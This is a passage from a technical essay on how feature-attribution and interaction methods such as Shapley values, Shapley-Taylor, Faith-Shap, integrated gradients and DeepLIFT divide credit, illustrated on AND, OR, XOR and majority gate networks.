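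$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\varnothing).$$

The unique part $U_i$ is the gain that remains in every context. The redundant part $R_i$ is how much the gain can fall when other features are present, and the synergistic part $S_i$ is how much it can rise. For a gate that outputs 1, the expected error is 1 minus the expected output, so $G_i(C)$ is the increase in output. The method therefore uses the same changes as the Shapley value but keeps the smallest, the first and the largest instead of averaging them.

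With coin-flip baselines, an input to XOR3 has no effect unless the other two are present, in which case its effect is 1/2. Its parts are $U=0$, $R=0$ and $S=1/2$, which is consistent with a pure interaction. The table gives the parts for an all-ones input under both baselines.

| Gate | Coin flips: $U$, $R$, $S$ | Baseline 0: $U$, $R$, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND3 | 1/8, 0, 3/8 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR3 | 0, 1/8, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
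| XOR3 | 0, 0, 1/2 | −1, 2, 0 |
| Majority | 0, 1/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

AND3 and OR3 give the results we would hope for under either baseline. But with a baseline of 0, XOR3 changes from pure synergy to redundancy with a negative unique part, and majority changes from pure redundancy to pure synergy, with parts identical to those of AND3. Aghilar and colleagues accept that the baseline is part of the definition and ask researchers to state it. Their sensitivity check compared uniform random values with values resampled from the data, which are nearly the same for fair bits.

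They also define a pair's synergy as the largest positive value of its discrete derivative in any context, and its redundancy as the size of the largest negative value. With a baseline of 0, synergy and redundancy are 1 and 0 in AND3, 0 and 1 in OR3, 1 and 1 in majority, and 2 and 2 in XOR3. This is a clear improvement on a signed average, which is 0 for both majority and XOR3. The two numbers still don't show which context produces which sign. In majority, the two inputs reinforce each other when the third is off, but in XOR3 they do so when it is on.

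These numbers describe how a feature's effect varies and don't divide up the output, so they can supplement a division of credit but can't replace one. Under coin flips, for example, the parts of the three XOR3 inputs add up to 3/2, while the output is only 1/2 above its average.

### Tests on trained networks

Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on XOR3 with a disconnected fourth input and on a mixture of XOR and AND, using five random seeds for each. They divided the sum of the absolute values of their own scores, $|U_i| + |S_{ij}| + |R_{ij}|$, by the absolute value of the signed pair score. A larger ratio is supposed to mean that the signed score misses more.

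| Index | XOR3 | XOR and AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 319.5 | 102.6 |
| Faith-Shap | 411.9 | 110.7 |
| Shapley interaction | 411.1 | 110.7 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | 411.1 | 110.7 |

These ratios don't match the theorem. On the exact gate, the numerator is 1/2 and the Shapley interaction score has a size of 1/4, so the ratio should be 2. A ratio of 411 would require a score of about 0.001. A likely explanation is that the scores were averaged over many inputs before the division. The score is +1/4 on half of the inputs and −1/4 on the other half, so the average is close to 0, and the ratio would mostly measure how much the scores cancel.

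The theorem also predicts that Faith-Shap at order 3, where the pair scores are 0, will give very different results from the Shapley interaction index. But the measured ratios are almost identical, as we would expect if both indices ran at order 2. A ratio above 1 is weak evidence in any case, because the ratio can't fall below 1 for a single input to a gate. The numerator includes the largest derivative in any context, while the signed score is an average of derivatives.

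A separate test with known answers used eight features: two redundant, two that worked as a pair, three that worked as a triple, and one that acted alone. The estimated unique parts correlated with the correct roles at 0.98, and the pair synergies at 0.91. Redundancy, the third proposed part, had much weaker support, with correlations of 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs.

Results on GPT-2 small were also mixed. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads on the indirect-object task, and predicted that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant. They report that the prediction held, but the three name movers had more synergy (0.27 on average) than redundancy (0.17). When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy, at 0.24 against 0.20.

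### The three-way split is also a choice

The split comes from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), which applies it to the drop in prediction error when a feature is added to a regression. Aghilar and colleagues adapted it to a fixed model, so they mask inputs instead of retraining. The method, called Hi-Fi, also has a version that measures information in bits.

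*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) shows that, for two inputs, the information version is one of a continuous range of splits with no negative parts. Hi-Fi gives the largest possible unique parts. MMI, which counts all the information from the less informative input as redundant, gives the smallest.

In an AND gate with two fair input bits, one input alone provides about 0.31 bits of information about the output, and both together provide 0.81.

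| Split | Unique, each input | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 |
| MMI | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Each row adds up to 0.81 bits, but the inputs share no information under Hi-Fi and have no unique information under MMI. OR gets the same numbers as AND because swapping on and off doesn't change the amount of information. Hi-Fi and MMI agree on two-input XOR, where neither input is informative alone, so both indices give one bit of synergy.

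## Why does the function not force one division of credit?

The truth table of AND determines how much credit there is to divide, but not who gets it. If input 1 gets $c_1$ and input 2 gets $c_2$, efficiency requires only that

$$c_1 + c_2 = 1.$$

Any two credits that sum to 1 meet this condition, including 1/2 and 1/2, 0 and 1, and 2 and −1. The dummy requirement doesn't exclude any of these pairs, because both inputs matter. Linearity doesn't either, since it only means that the pair chosen here also determines the credits for OR and XOR. Symmetry is needed to select 1/2 and 1/2.

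Swapping the gate's inputs leaves its output unchanged, but that symmetry alone doesn't require equal credit. Whether credit must be equal also depends on whether anything outside the gate should count, such as one input controlling the other.

### Credit that depends on the order

Suppose we always switch on input 1 before input 2 and credit each input with the change it makes. The credits are 0 and 1 in AND, 1 and 0 in OR, and 1 and −1 in XOR. In each network, they add up to the change in output from switching on both inputs. A fixed order gives each Möbius coefficient to whichever member of its set comes last, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally among the members.

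*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) argues that unequal credit can be better when one feature causes another. Suppose a relay makes switch 2 copy switch 1, and both are closed half the time. The paper uses the conditional value function, which gives each switch a Shapley value of 1/4 for AND at (1,1), the same as when one handle moved both switches. If the cause is always added first, switch 1 gets 1/2 and switch 2 gets 0, because the position of switch 2 adds no information once we know the position of switch 1.

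An asymmetric Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contribution over orders of the features, with any weights we choose. Putting causes before their effects favours explanations in terms of root causes, and the reverse order favours immediate causes. We don't need to know the whole causal structure, because we can give equal weight to all orders consistent with the relations we know.

Frye and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict several of the later features, and it gets credit for that under the causal order.

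Going first doesn't always increase a feature's credit, however. With a baseline of 0, switch 1 gets all the credit in OR and none in AND when it goes first. It gets more credit in the relay example because the pair's coefficient under the conditional function is −1/2, and all of that is subtracted from switch 2's credit. The order therefore determines which effect we measure, and we need a reason from outside the gate to choose an order.

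If the order "1, then 2" has probability $w$, the AND credits are $1-w$ and $w$. These cover only the segment of the line between (0,1) and (1,0). Frye and colleagues state that weighted orders are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy, but this is true only with a further condition. Another rule that satisfies all three always gives each input its own coefficient, then adds twice the pair's coefficient to input 1's credit and subtracts the pair's coefficient from input 2's. It gives AND credits of 2 and −1. We can exclude it by requiring that no input gets negative credit if it never lowers the output.

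### The line for AND3

Symmetry settles the division only while single features receive all the credit. At maximum order 2, pairs have scores too. Every value function is a weighted sum of AND gates, so by linearity we only have to choose the scores for those. In AND3, symmetry gives all three inputs the same score $a$ and all three pairs the same score $b$. Every input matters, so the dummy requirement has no effect, and efficiency leaves

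$$3a + 3b = 1.$$

An AND gate with $t$ inputs has $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, so its scores must satisfy

$$t\,a_t + \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,b_t = 1.$$

At order 1 there is no pair term, so $a_t = 1/t$, which is the Shapley value. At order 2, each gate with two or more inputs gives one equation in two unknowns. Any solution works, even $a = 5$ and $b = -14/3$ for AND3, because extending the chosen scores to other functions by linearity gives an index that satisfies all four requirements.

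Dhamdhere and colleagues use this argument to explain why they need a fifth axiom. They also mention applying the Shapley value twice as an alternative to their own index. Their index, this alternative and Faith-Shap are three published answers on the line.

| Method | Each input of AND3 | Each pair | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | Single inputs get no share of a larger set's joint effect |
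| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | The scores are the best fit to the outputs on all subsets |
| Shapley value applied twice | 1/9 | 2/9 | The rule that divides the output also divides each credit |

To apply the Shapley value twice, we first calculate one input's Shapley value for every set of inputs that might be present. In AND3, input 1 has a value of 1/3 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. This function is one third of AND3, so its Shapley values are 1/9 for each input. The 1/9 for input 1 is that input's single score. The 1/9 for input 2 counts towards the pair (1,2), as does the 1/9 that input 1 gets when we divide input 2's credit, so the pair's score is 2/9. Dhamdhere and colleagues write that the method gives single features and pairs equal scores, which is true only if we count (1,2) and (2,1) as separate pairs.

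They left open which axiom would lead to this index. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that the index is the only linear one that divides the joint effects in these proportions. But their theorem takes the proportions as a premise, so it gives no independent reason to prefer them.

The double Shapley value is also unusual on two-input AND, where it gives each input 1/4 and the pair 1/2, although neither input does anything alone and the pair can have its own score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this as a defect and propose a version that doesn't split the joint effect of a set if the set is small enough to have its own score. The revised index gives each input of AND 0 and the pair 1, as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do, but its scores for AND3 are still 1/9 and 2/9, so indices that agree on AND can differ on AND3.

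### Pure interactions and their shares

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn put the choice in a general form that also covers continuous inputs. They define a pure interaction of a set of features as a function that depends on exactly those features and is 0 whenever any of them equals its baseline. For example, with a baseline of 0, the function

$$x_1^2 + \sin x_2 + x_1x_2^2$$

has a pure effect of $x_1$, a pure effect of $x_2$ and a pure interaction of the pair, in that order. They prove that, once we fix the baseline, every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. On the gates, the pure interactions are the unanimity functions multiplied by their Möbius coefficients.

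A linear method then amounts to a rule for distributing each pure interaction among the sets that can have scores. The familiar requirements become conditions on the shares:

- Efficiency makes the shares add up to 1.
- Dummy restricts them to subsets of the interacting features.
- Symmetry makes the shares of equally large subsets equal.
- The interaction distribution axiom of Shapley-Taylor sends an interaction that is too large for the explanation only to sets of the maximum size.

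So when methods disagree on a gate, they disagree about shares. For example, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the pair's coefficient, while a fixed order gives all of it to one feature and none to the other.

The function determines the quantities to distribute but not how to divide them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it unlikely that one method is best, and recommend choosing by purpose. Someone looking for strong interactions of one particular size may prefer a method that sends larger effects to sets of that size. Someone interested in all sizes up to the maximum may prefer a repeated rule such as the double Shapley value.

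### Is the full list of coefficients the answer?

The disagreement over AND3 disappears if we drop the limit on set size. At order 3, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the Möbius coefficients, which describe the function completely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that this list of coefficients is the only one that satisfies four conditions, for continuous functions as well as gates. One could read these results as showing that the function forces the coefficients as the answer and that the other indices only summarize them.

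The list describes the gate well but doesn't divide the joint effects. For AND, it assigns 1 to the pair and 0 to each input. This is correct, but two people who each own a switch can't use it to split the electricity bill. To get a number for each owner, they have to distribute the pair's coefficient, which again allows any split on the line $c_1 + c_2 = 1$.

The building blocks of the list are also a choice. The Möbius coefficients write a function as a sum of ANDs, but a sum of ORs works just as well. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, prove that every value function has exactly one description of each kind. The OR coefficient of a nonempty set $S$ is

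$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L).$$

The table lists the coefficients of each single input, each pair and the triple.

| Gate | In AND terms | In OR terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| OR | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| XOR | 1, −2 | −1, 2 |
| AND3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| OR3 | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| XOR3 | 1, −2, 4 | 1, −2, 4 |

OR3 has seven effects when written in AND terms but only one in OR terms, and AND3 is the reverse. XOR3 has seven in either case. It needs only one parity function, besides a constant, when written as a Fourier expansion.

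Both lists can be unique because the OR list satisfies only three of the four conditions in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem. It fails the baseline condition, which requires $S$ to have a coefficient of 0 if the output stays constant whenever the features outside $S$ are at their baselines. In AND, for instance, input 1 has no effect while input 2 is off, yet its OR coefficient is 1.

But we could instead require a coefficient of 0 if $S$ has no effect while the features outside it keep their *input* values. Exchanging present and absent features in the original proof shows that only the OR list meets this new set of conditions. For single features, the two lists reproduce the simplest ablation tests, with addition credit as the AND coefficient and removal credit as the OR coefficient. Choosing the Möbius coefficients therefore means measuring effects with the other features off instead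 of on.

Researchers use OR terms in practice. For example, *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024) explains image generators using only OR interactions.

### Choosing the shortest description

Li and Zhang allow AND and OR terms in the same explanation. Their example of an AND is "take it easy", where all three words must appear for the phrase to mean "calm down". In "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make a film review negative, so those words form an OR. With both kinds of term available, many explanations reproduce the network exactly, and Li and Zhang choose among them by sparsity. They divide the value function into two parts, $v = v_{\text{AND}} + v_{\text{OR}}$, describe each part in its own terms, and adjust the division to minimize

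$$\sum_{S} |I_{\text{AND}}(S)| + \sum_{S} |I_{\text{OR}}(S)|.$$

A sum of absolute values, known as a Lasso penalty, tends to push small effects to exactly zero. For the gates, we can find the minimum by hand.

| Gate | Total with AND terms only | With OR terms only | Minimum with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| OR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| AND3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| OR3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
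| XOR3 | 13 | 13 | 7 |

The results for AND and OR match how a person would describe these gates. The result for XOR is also natural, since the minimum of 2 comes from writing XOR as OR minus AND, meaning "at least one but not both".

Sparsity does not always single out one explanation, though. XOR3 reaches its minimum of 7 in at least two ways:

- OR3, minus the AND of each pair, plus three times AND3
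- AND3, minus the OR of each pair, plus three times OR3

In one explanation the pairs act as ANDs, and in the other they act as ORs. Both explanations, and any weighted average of the two, are correct on all eight subsets and have the same total of 7.

The same problem arises with an even simpler function, $x_1 + x_2$. It has no interaction, and its two single effects total 2. But it also equals AND plus OR, which total 2 as well. The penalty is therefore the same for "two separate inputs" and "one AND and one OR". In such a tie, the outcome may depend on where the search begins. Li and Zhang usually start by giving half of $v$ to each part, which for this function leaves only single effects.

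They also accept small errors to get a shorter explanation, and suggest a limit of 5% of the total change in output for each subset. This is reasonable with real networks, where noise creates many spurious effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that a little noise in the output can change the extracted interactions considerably, especially those of large sets. That paper uses both AND and OR terms to illustrate that high-order effects are close to zero, but only AND terms to count the large effects.

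A short explanation is easier to read than a long one, which is a good reason to prefer it. That reason concerns the reader, and the gate's outputs are the same under all of these descriptions. Even the shortest description reduces OR3 to one effect of the triple without dividing that effect among the switches.

### Do natural axioms force an answer?

Perhaps adding a fifth natural requirement to the four would leave only one way to divide the credit. For single features, four requirements are enough to determine the Shapley value uniquely, although replacing efficiency with the merger property gives the Banzhaf value instead.

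For pairs, the candidates for a fifth requirement contradict one another. The interaction distribution axiom gives each input of AND3 a score of 0, but Faith-Shap's best-fit premise gives it a negative score under any permitted weights, so no index can satisfy both. Tsai and colleagues object that the rival axioms mainly serve to make an index unique, but this doesn't show that the axioms are false.

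Switching on an input of AND3 never lowers the output, so it seems natural to rule out negative scores. This excludes Faith-Shap but still allows every $a$ from 0 to 1/3, including the Shapley-Taylor score of 0 and the double Shapley score of 1/9.

Another attractive condition is the merger property for pairs, which Faith-Banzhaf satisfies without efficiency. Requiring both the merger property and efficiency gives each pair of AND3 a score of 1/2 and each input −1/6. These scores match Faith-Shap's, but they don't independently support that index, because the match fails at four inputs, where the two conditions give each pair 1/4 and each input −1/8. The result is another index that satisfies all four original requirements, and the merger property sounds no less natural than the other conditions.

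Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list 16 axioms from the literature besides efficiency, linearity and dummy, and note that no method satisfies them all. A set of axioms can force a unique division of credit, but we can't derive the choice of axioms from the function.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a well-known negative result about what a user can infer about a model from its credits. It may be mistaken for a proof that the function does not force one division of credit. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that methods are bound to disagree.

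Suppose the user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little from its current value. There are two candidates, such as "rises" and "falls", and the user has to choose between them from the credits alone. A test's specificity is its worst-case probability of being right about models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

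$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than the user could do by guessing without looking at the credits.

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy efficiency and a weak form of linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the credit it would get from its own function. The feature must vary continuously or take more than a few values, and the baseline must sometimes lie outside the small range that the user cares about. The class of possible models must include models that combine either candidate behaviour near the input with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

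Two lamps with dimmers illustrate the proof. In each case the dial $d$ is at 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The first lamp has brightness $d$, and the second has brightness $\min(3d,\, 1-d)$. Both lamps have brightness 0 when $d = 0$ and 0.5 when $d = 0.5$, so efficiency gives the dial a credit of 0.5 in either case. Turning the dial up from 0.5 makes the first lamp brighter and the second dimmer. The credit depends only on the brightness at the two endpoints, so it can't show whether turning the dial up will brighten or dim a lamp.

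These lamps have one input each, so there is no joint effect to divide. Every method the theorem covers gives them the same credit. The theorem is about different functions that get the same credit, whereas the problem with AND is that one function allows more than one division of credit. The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs that can only be 0 or 1, or to a gate whose outputs we already know. And it can't show that the requirements conflict, because it assumes that a method satisfies them, as the Shapley value does.

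The theorem has a counterpart for the gates. AND and OR get the same Shapley credits, so someone who sees only the credits can't tell whether removing one input would change the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem differently, as a proof that linear models can't capture models with many linear pieces. The theorem doesn't require many pieces, as the dimmer example shows with only two. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups of features instead of individual ones. On AND, that would credit the pair, as the Möbius coefficients do, but the two owners would still have to agree on how to split that credit.

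The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks could do better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, with ten networks for each, by checking how well attribution methods could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Two popular methods that satisfy efficiency, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between the baseline and the input), were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

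They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on enough inputs to answer it. For ten features and a model whose output changes slowly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a two-input gate, four runs are enough to answer every question of this kind, but the results for AND still fit every pair of credits on the line $c_1 + c_2 = 1$.

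## Does knowing every weight settle the division?

The truth table of AND doesn't determine how to split the credit between its two inputs. But a hand-set network has weights as well as a truth table, and they might show that one input does more of the work. Consider two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

Both networks output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so both compute AND. The first network gives the inputs equal weights, while the second gives input 1 twice the weight of input 2. The Shapley value depends only on the four outputs, so it assigns each input 1/2 in both networks. A method that divides the credit differently in the two networks has to use something about them besides their outputs.

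### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses what happens between 0 and 1. Suppose we replace the switches with dimmers and turn them all up together, from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. The method averages an input's gradient over the whole way and multiplies it by the input's total change:

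$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The credits add up to the change in output, so the method satisfies efficiency. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, trace the method to the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value from players who are either in or out to continuous quantities.

With a baseline of 0 and an input of (1,1), both inputs equal $t$ as they rise from 0 to 1. In the first AND network, the ReLU receives $2t - 1$, so the output is 0 until $t = 1/2$. After that, both gradients are 1, and each input gets a credit of $1 \times 1/2 = 1/2$. In the second network, the ReLU receives $3t - 2$, so the output is 0 until $t = 2/3$. Over the last third of the path, the gradients are 2 and 1, so the credits are 2/3 and 1/3.

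Changing the weights of an AND network can produce any other split into two positive credits that sum to 1. For any $a$ and $b$ of at least 1, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax_1 + bx_2 - (a+b-1))$ computes AND, and integrated gradients gives its inputs credits of $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$. For example, the inputs of $\mathrm{ReLU}(9x_1 + x_2 - 9)$ get 9/10 and 1/10.

Integrated gradients gives the same credits as the Shapley value on the six standard networks for AND, OR, XOR and their three-input versions. Swapping two inputs of these networks never changes the output, even when the inputs take values between 0 and 1. Janizek and colleagues list equal credit for such inputs among the method's properties. Efficiency, which requires the credits to add up to the total change in output, then determines the amounts. In the XOR network, each input's gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from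 (0, 0) to (1, 1) and −1 over the second half, so both credits are 0.

### A product that computes AND

A function doesn't have to be a ReLU network to compute AND. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use the term $x_1x_2^2$ to compare attribution methods. On inputs of 0 and 1, squaring changes nothing, so this is AND again. Their results at (1,1) are:

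| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient at the actual input, without averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline. Its credits here add up to three times the output. Integrated gradients divides the credit in the same proportions, but its credits add up to the output. For a product $x_1^a x_2^b$, those proportions match the exponents, so input 1 gets the share $a/(a+b)$.

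Suppose a lamp is wired in series with three switches. One handle moves the first switch, and a second handle moves the other two together. The Shapley value gives each switch 1/3 of the credit, so the second handle gets 2/3 if we add up the credit of its switches. If we treat each handle as one feature, each gets 1/2. Removing one of the second handle's switches wouldn't change how the lamp behaves. Whether this redundant switch should get credit depends on whether we are explaining the circuit's parts or its behaviour.

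Baniecki and colleagues also propose a way to find the interactions behind any method's credits. They keep feature $i$ present and measure how much adding feature $j$ changes the credit of $i$, averaging with Shapley weights if there are other features. On $x_1x_2^2$ with integrated gradients, input 1 gets no credit when input 2 is absent and 1/3 when it is present, so input 2's influence on input 1's credit is 1/3. Input 1's influence on input 2's credit is 2/3. Neither input has an effect alone, and the two influences add up to the joint effect of 1.

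Janizek and colleagues' Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients to its own credits, instead gives input 1 an individual score of 1/9, input 2 a score of 4/9, and the pair the remaining 4/9. Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage, because part of a pure joint effect ends up in the individual scores. Their own method avoids leakage and, when it starts from the Shapley value, also recovers the Shapley-Taylor pair scores at order 2. In AND3, for instance, each input has an influence of 1/6 on each other input's credit, so each pair gets 1/3. But the method takes the original credits as given. For $x_1x_2^2$, they remain 1/3 and 2/3 if we start from integrated gradients, or 1/2 each if we start from the Shapley value.

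### Wiring or behaviour between 0 and 1?

Integrated gradients ignores the wiring, as the Shapley value does. It splits credit differently in the two AND networks because their outputs differ at inputs between 0 and 1, even though their truth tables match. For example, when $x_1=1/2$ and $x_2=1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1/2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ outputs 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. It requires a method to give such networks the same credits, and calls this requirement implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies it because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activation back through the layers, does not satisfy it.

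We can see this by rewiring the second AND network as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_2)\bigr).$$

For all inputs between 0 and 1, the rewired network has the same output as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$. In the original wiring, switching on input 1 raises the number going into the ReLU by 2, and switching on input 2 raises it by 1, so DeepLIFT splits the output 2/3 to 1/3. In the new wiring, the first inner unit rises from 0 to 1 and the second falls from 1 to 0. Each change raises the number going into the outer unit by 1, so DeepLIFT gives each input 1/2.

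| AND network | Shapley | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| The same function, rewired | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The Shapley value depends on the network's outputs at the corners, where each feature is set to either its baseline or its actual value. Integrated gradients depends on the outputs along the path from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT also depends on how the hidden units compute the output.

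### Two ways to build XOR

For XOR at (1,1), the output is 0 and so is its change from the baseline. Two networks reach this 0 in different ways:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

When both inputs are on, the first network's hidden units output 2 and 1, and their contributions of +2 and −2 to the output cancel. In the second network, neither hidden unit fires. The first network computes "at least one input, but not both", and the second computes "either input without the other".

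If the weight of −2 in the first network changed to −1.9, the output at (1,1) would rise to 0.1, but no change to the second network's output weights would affect its output there. At the same input, removing the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ from the first network raises the output from 0 to 2, while removing either unit from the second leaves the output unchanged. Shapley values don't reflect this difference, because they are 0 for both inputs in both networks.

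But the weights don't necessarily contain a better division. Suppose we trace the +2 and −2 in the first network back to the inputs. The +2 comes from a plain sum, so each input contributes 1. The −2 comes from $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, which is an AND gate, so to divide it we need a rule for AND, which is what we were looking for. Because the weights are equal, assigning −1 to each input looks natural, but the weights are also consistent with assigning all of the −2 to input 2, as happens when we switch on input 1 first.

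Integrated gradients has a different problem with the second network. When both dimmers move together, $x_1 - x_2$ stays at 0, where the ReLU has a kink and no gradient. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the method is undefined for the same reason on $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which is another way to write OR. Software usually sets the gradient at the kink to 0, so it returns 0 for both inputs. The credits are 1 and −1 if we keep the first dimmer slightly ahead of the second, and −1 and 1 if we keep it slightly behind. These are the credits for switching on input 1 first and input 2 first, respectively, so even a tiny change to the path amounts to choosing an order.

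### Should credit follow the function or the mechanism?

Janizek and colleagues argue that without implementation invariance, credits could encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure. The rewired AND network supports their argument. An engineer might rewrite one version as the other to make it run faster, and nobody using it could notice any change. It would be odd for input 1 to lose a sixth of the credit as a result.

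Suppose one member of a committee has two votes, another has one, and a motion needs three. Both must agree for a motion to pass, so the member with two votes has no more power than the other. Banzhaf's complaint about Nassau County rested on this difference between votes and power. By this reasoning, if two features in an AND network have weights of 2 and 1, the weights don't justify giving the first feature 2/3 of the credit.

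Those who would divide credit by mechanism can reply that people look inside a network to find out how it works. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that equal Shapley shares look wrong once we know how a function produces its output, and Baniecki and colleagues criticize Shapley interactions for overlooking what happens inside the model. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes implementation invariance in its definitions but notes that methods could also depend on the implementation. Someone who wants to repair or edit the first XOR network needs to know about its cancelling units, even if its users don't.

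Both arguments are sound for their own purposes. Even people who agree that only the function matters still have to decide which input values count. If the inputs are dimmers, the 2/3 for input 1 describes an effect users could observe, since dimming input 1 halfway turns the lamp off and dimming input 2 halfway doesn't. If the inputs are switches, the same 2/3 depends on outputs at halfway settings, which never occur.

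### Finding the mechanism in a trained network

The mechanism, at least, is clear in the hand-set XOR networks. It is less clear in trained networks, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* when they trained small networks on logic gates and counted the explanations that fit. Their first example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively.

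They searched in two directions, starting first from circuits, the parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, so that each unit's activations matched the gate's 0s and 1s. The second search started from an algorithm, such as a combination of ANDs and ORs, and looked for groups of units that behaved like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed.

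The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second search tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other gates, other random seeds and hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of explanations per network rose steeply with size:

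| Search | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that started from algorithms, and none had exactly one in the search that started from circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

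The counts depend on what we accept as a different explanation. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it matches different units. But the larger experiments skipped the densest circuits, so their circuit counts are too low. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that also requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a rival with one more unit could still be right.

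Only one explanation of the hand-set network $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ passes the same kind of test. The network's first hidden unit outputs 0, 1 or 2. We could read this unit as OR, by separating 0 from 1 and 2, or as AND, by separating 2 from 0 and 1. The second unit is an AND. If we read both as AND, the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) get the same pair of readings but have different outputs, so we have to read the first unit as OR. Identifying this single mechanism still doesn't determine how to divide the −2 from the AND unit between its two inputs. For a trained network, anyone who wants credit to follow the mechanism also has to choose which mechanism to use.

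### AttributionLab and its answer key

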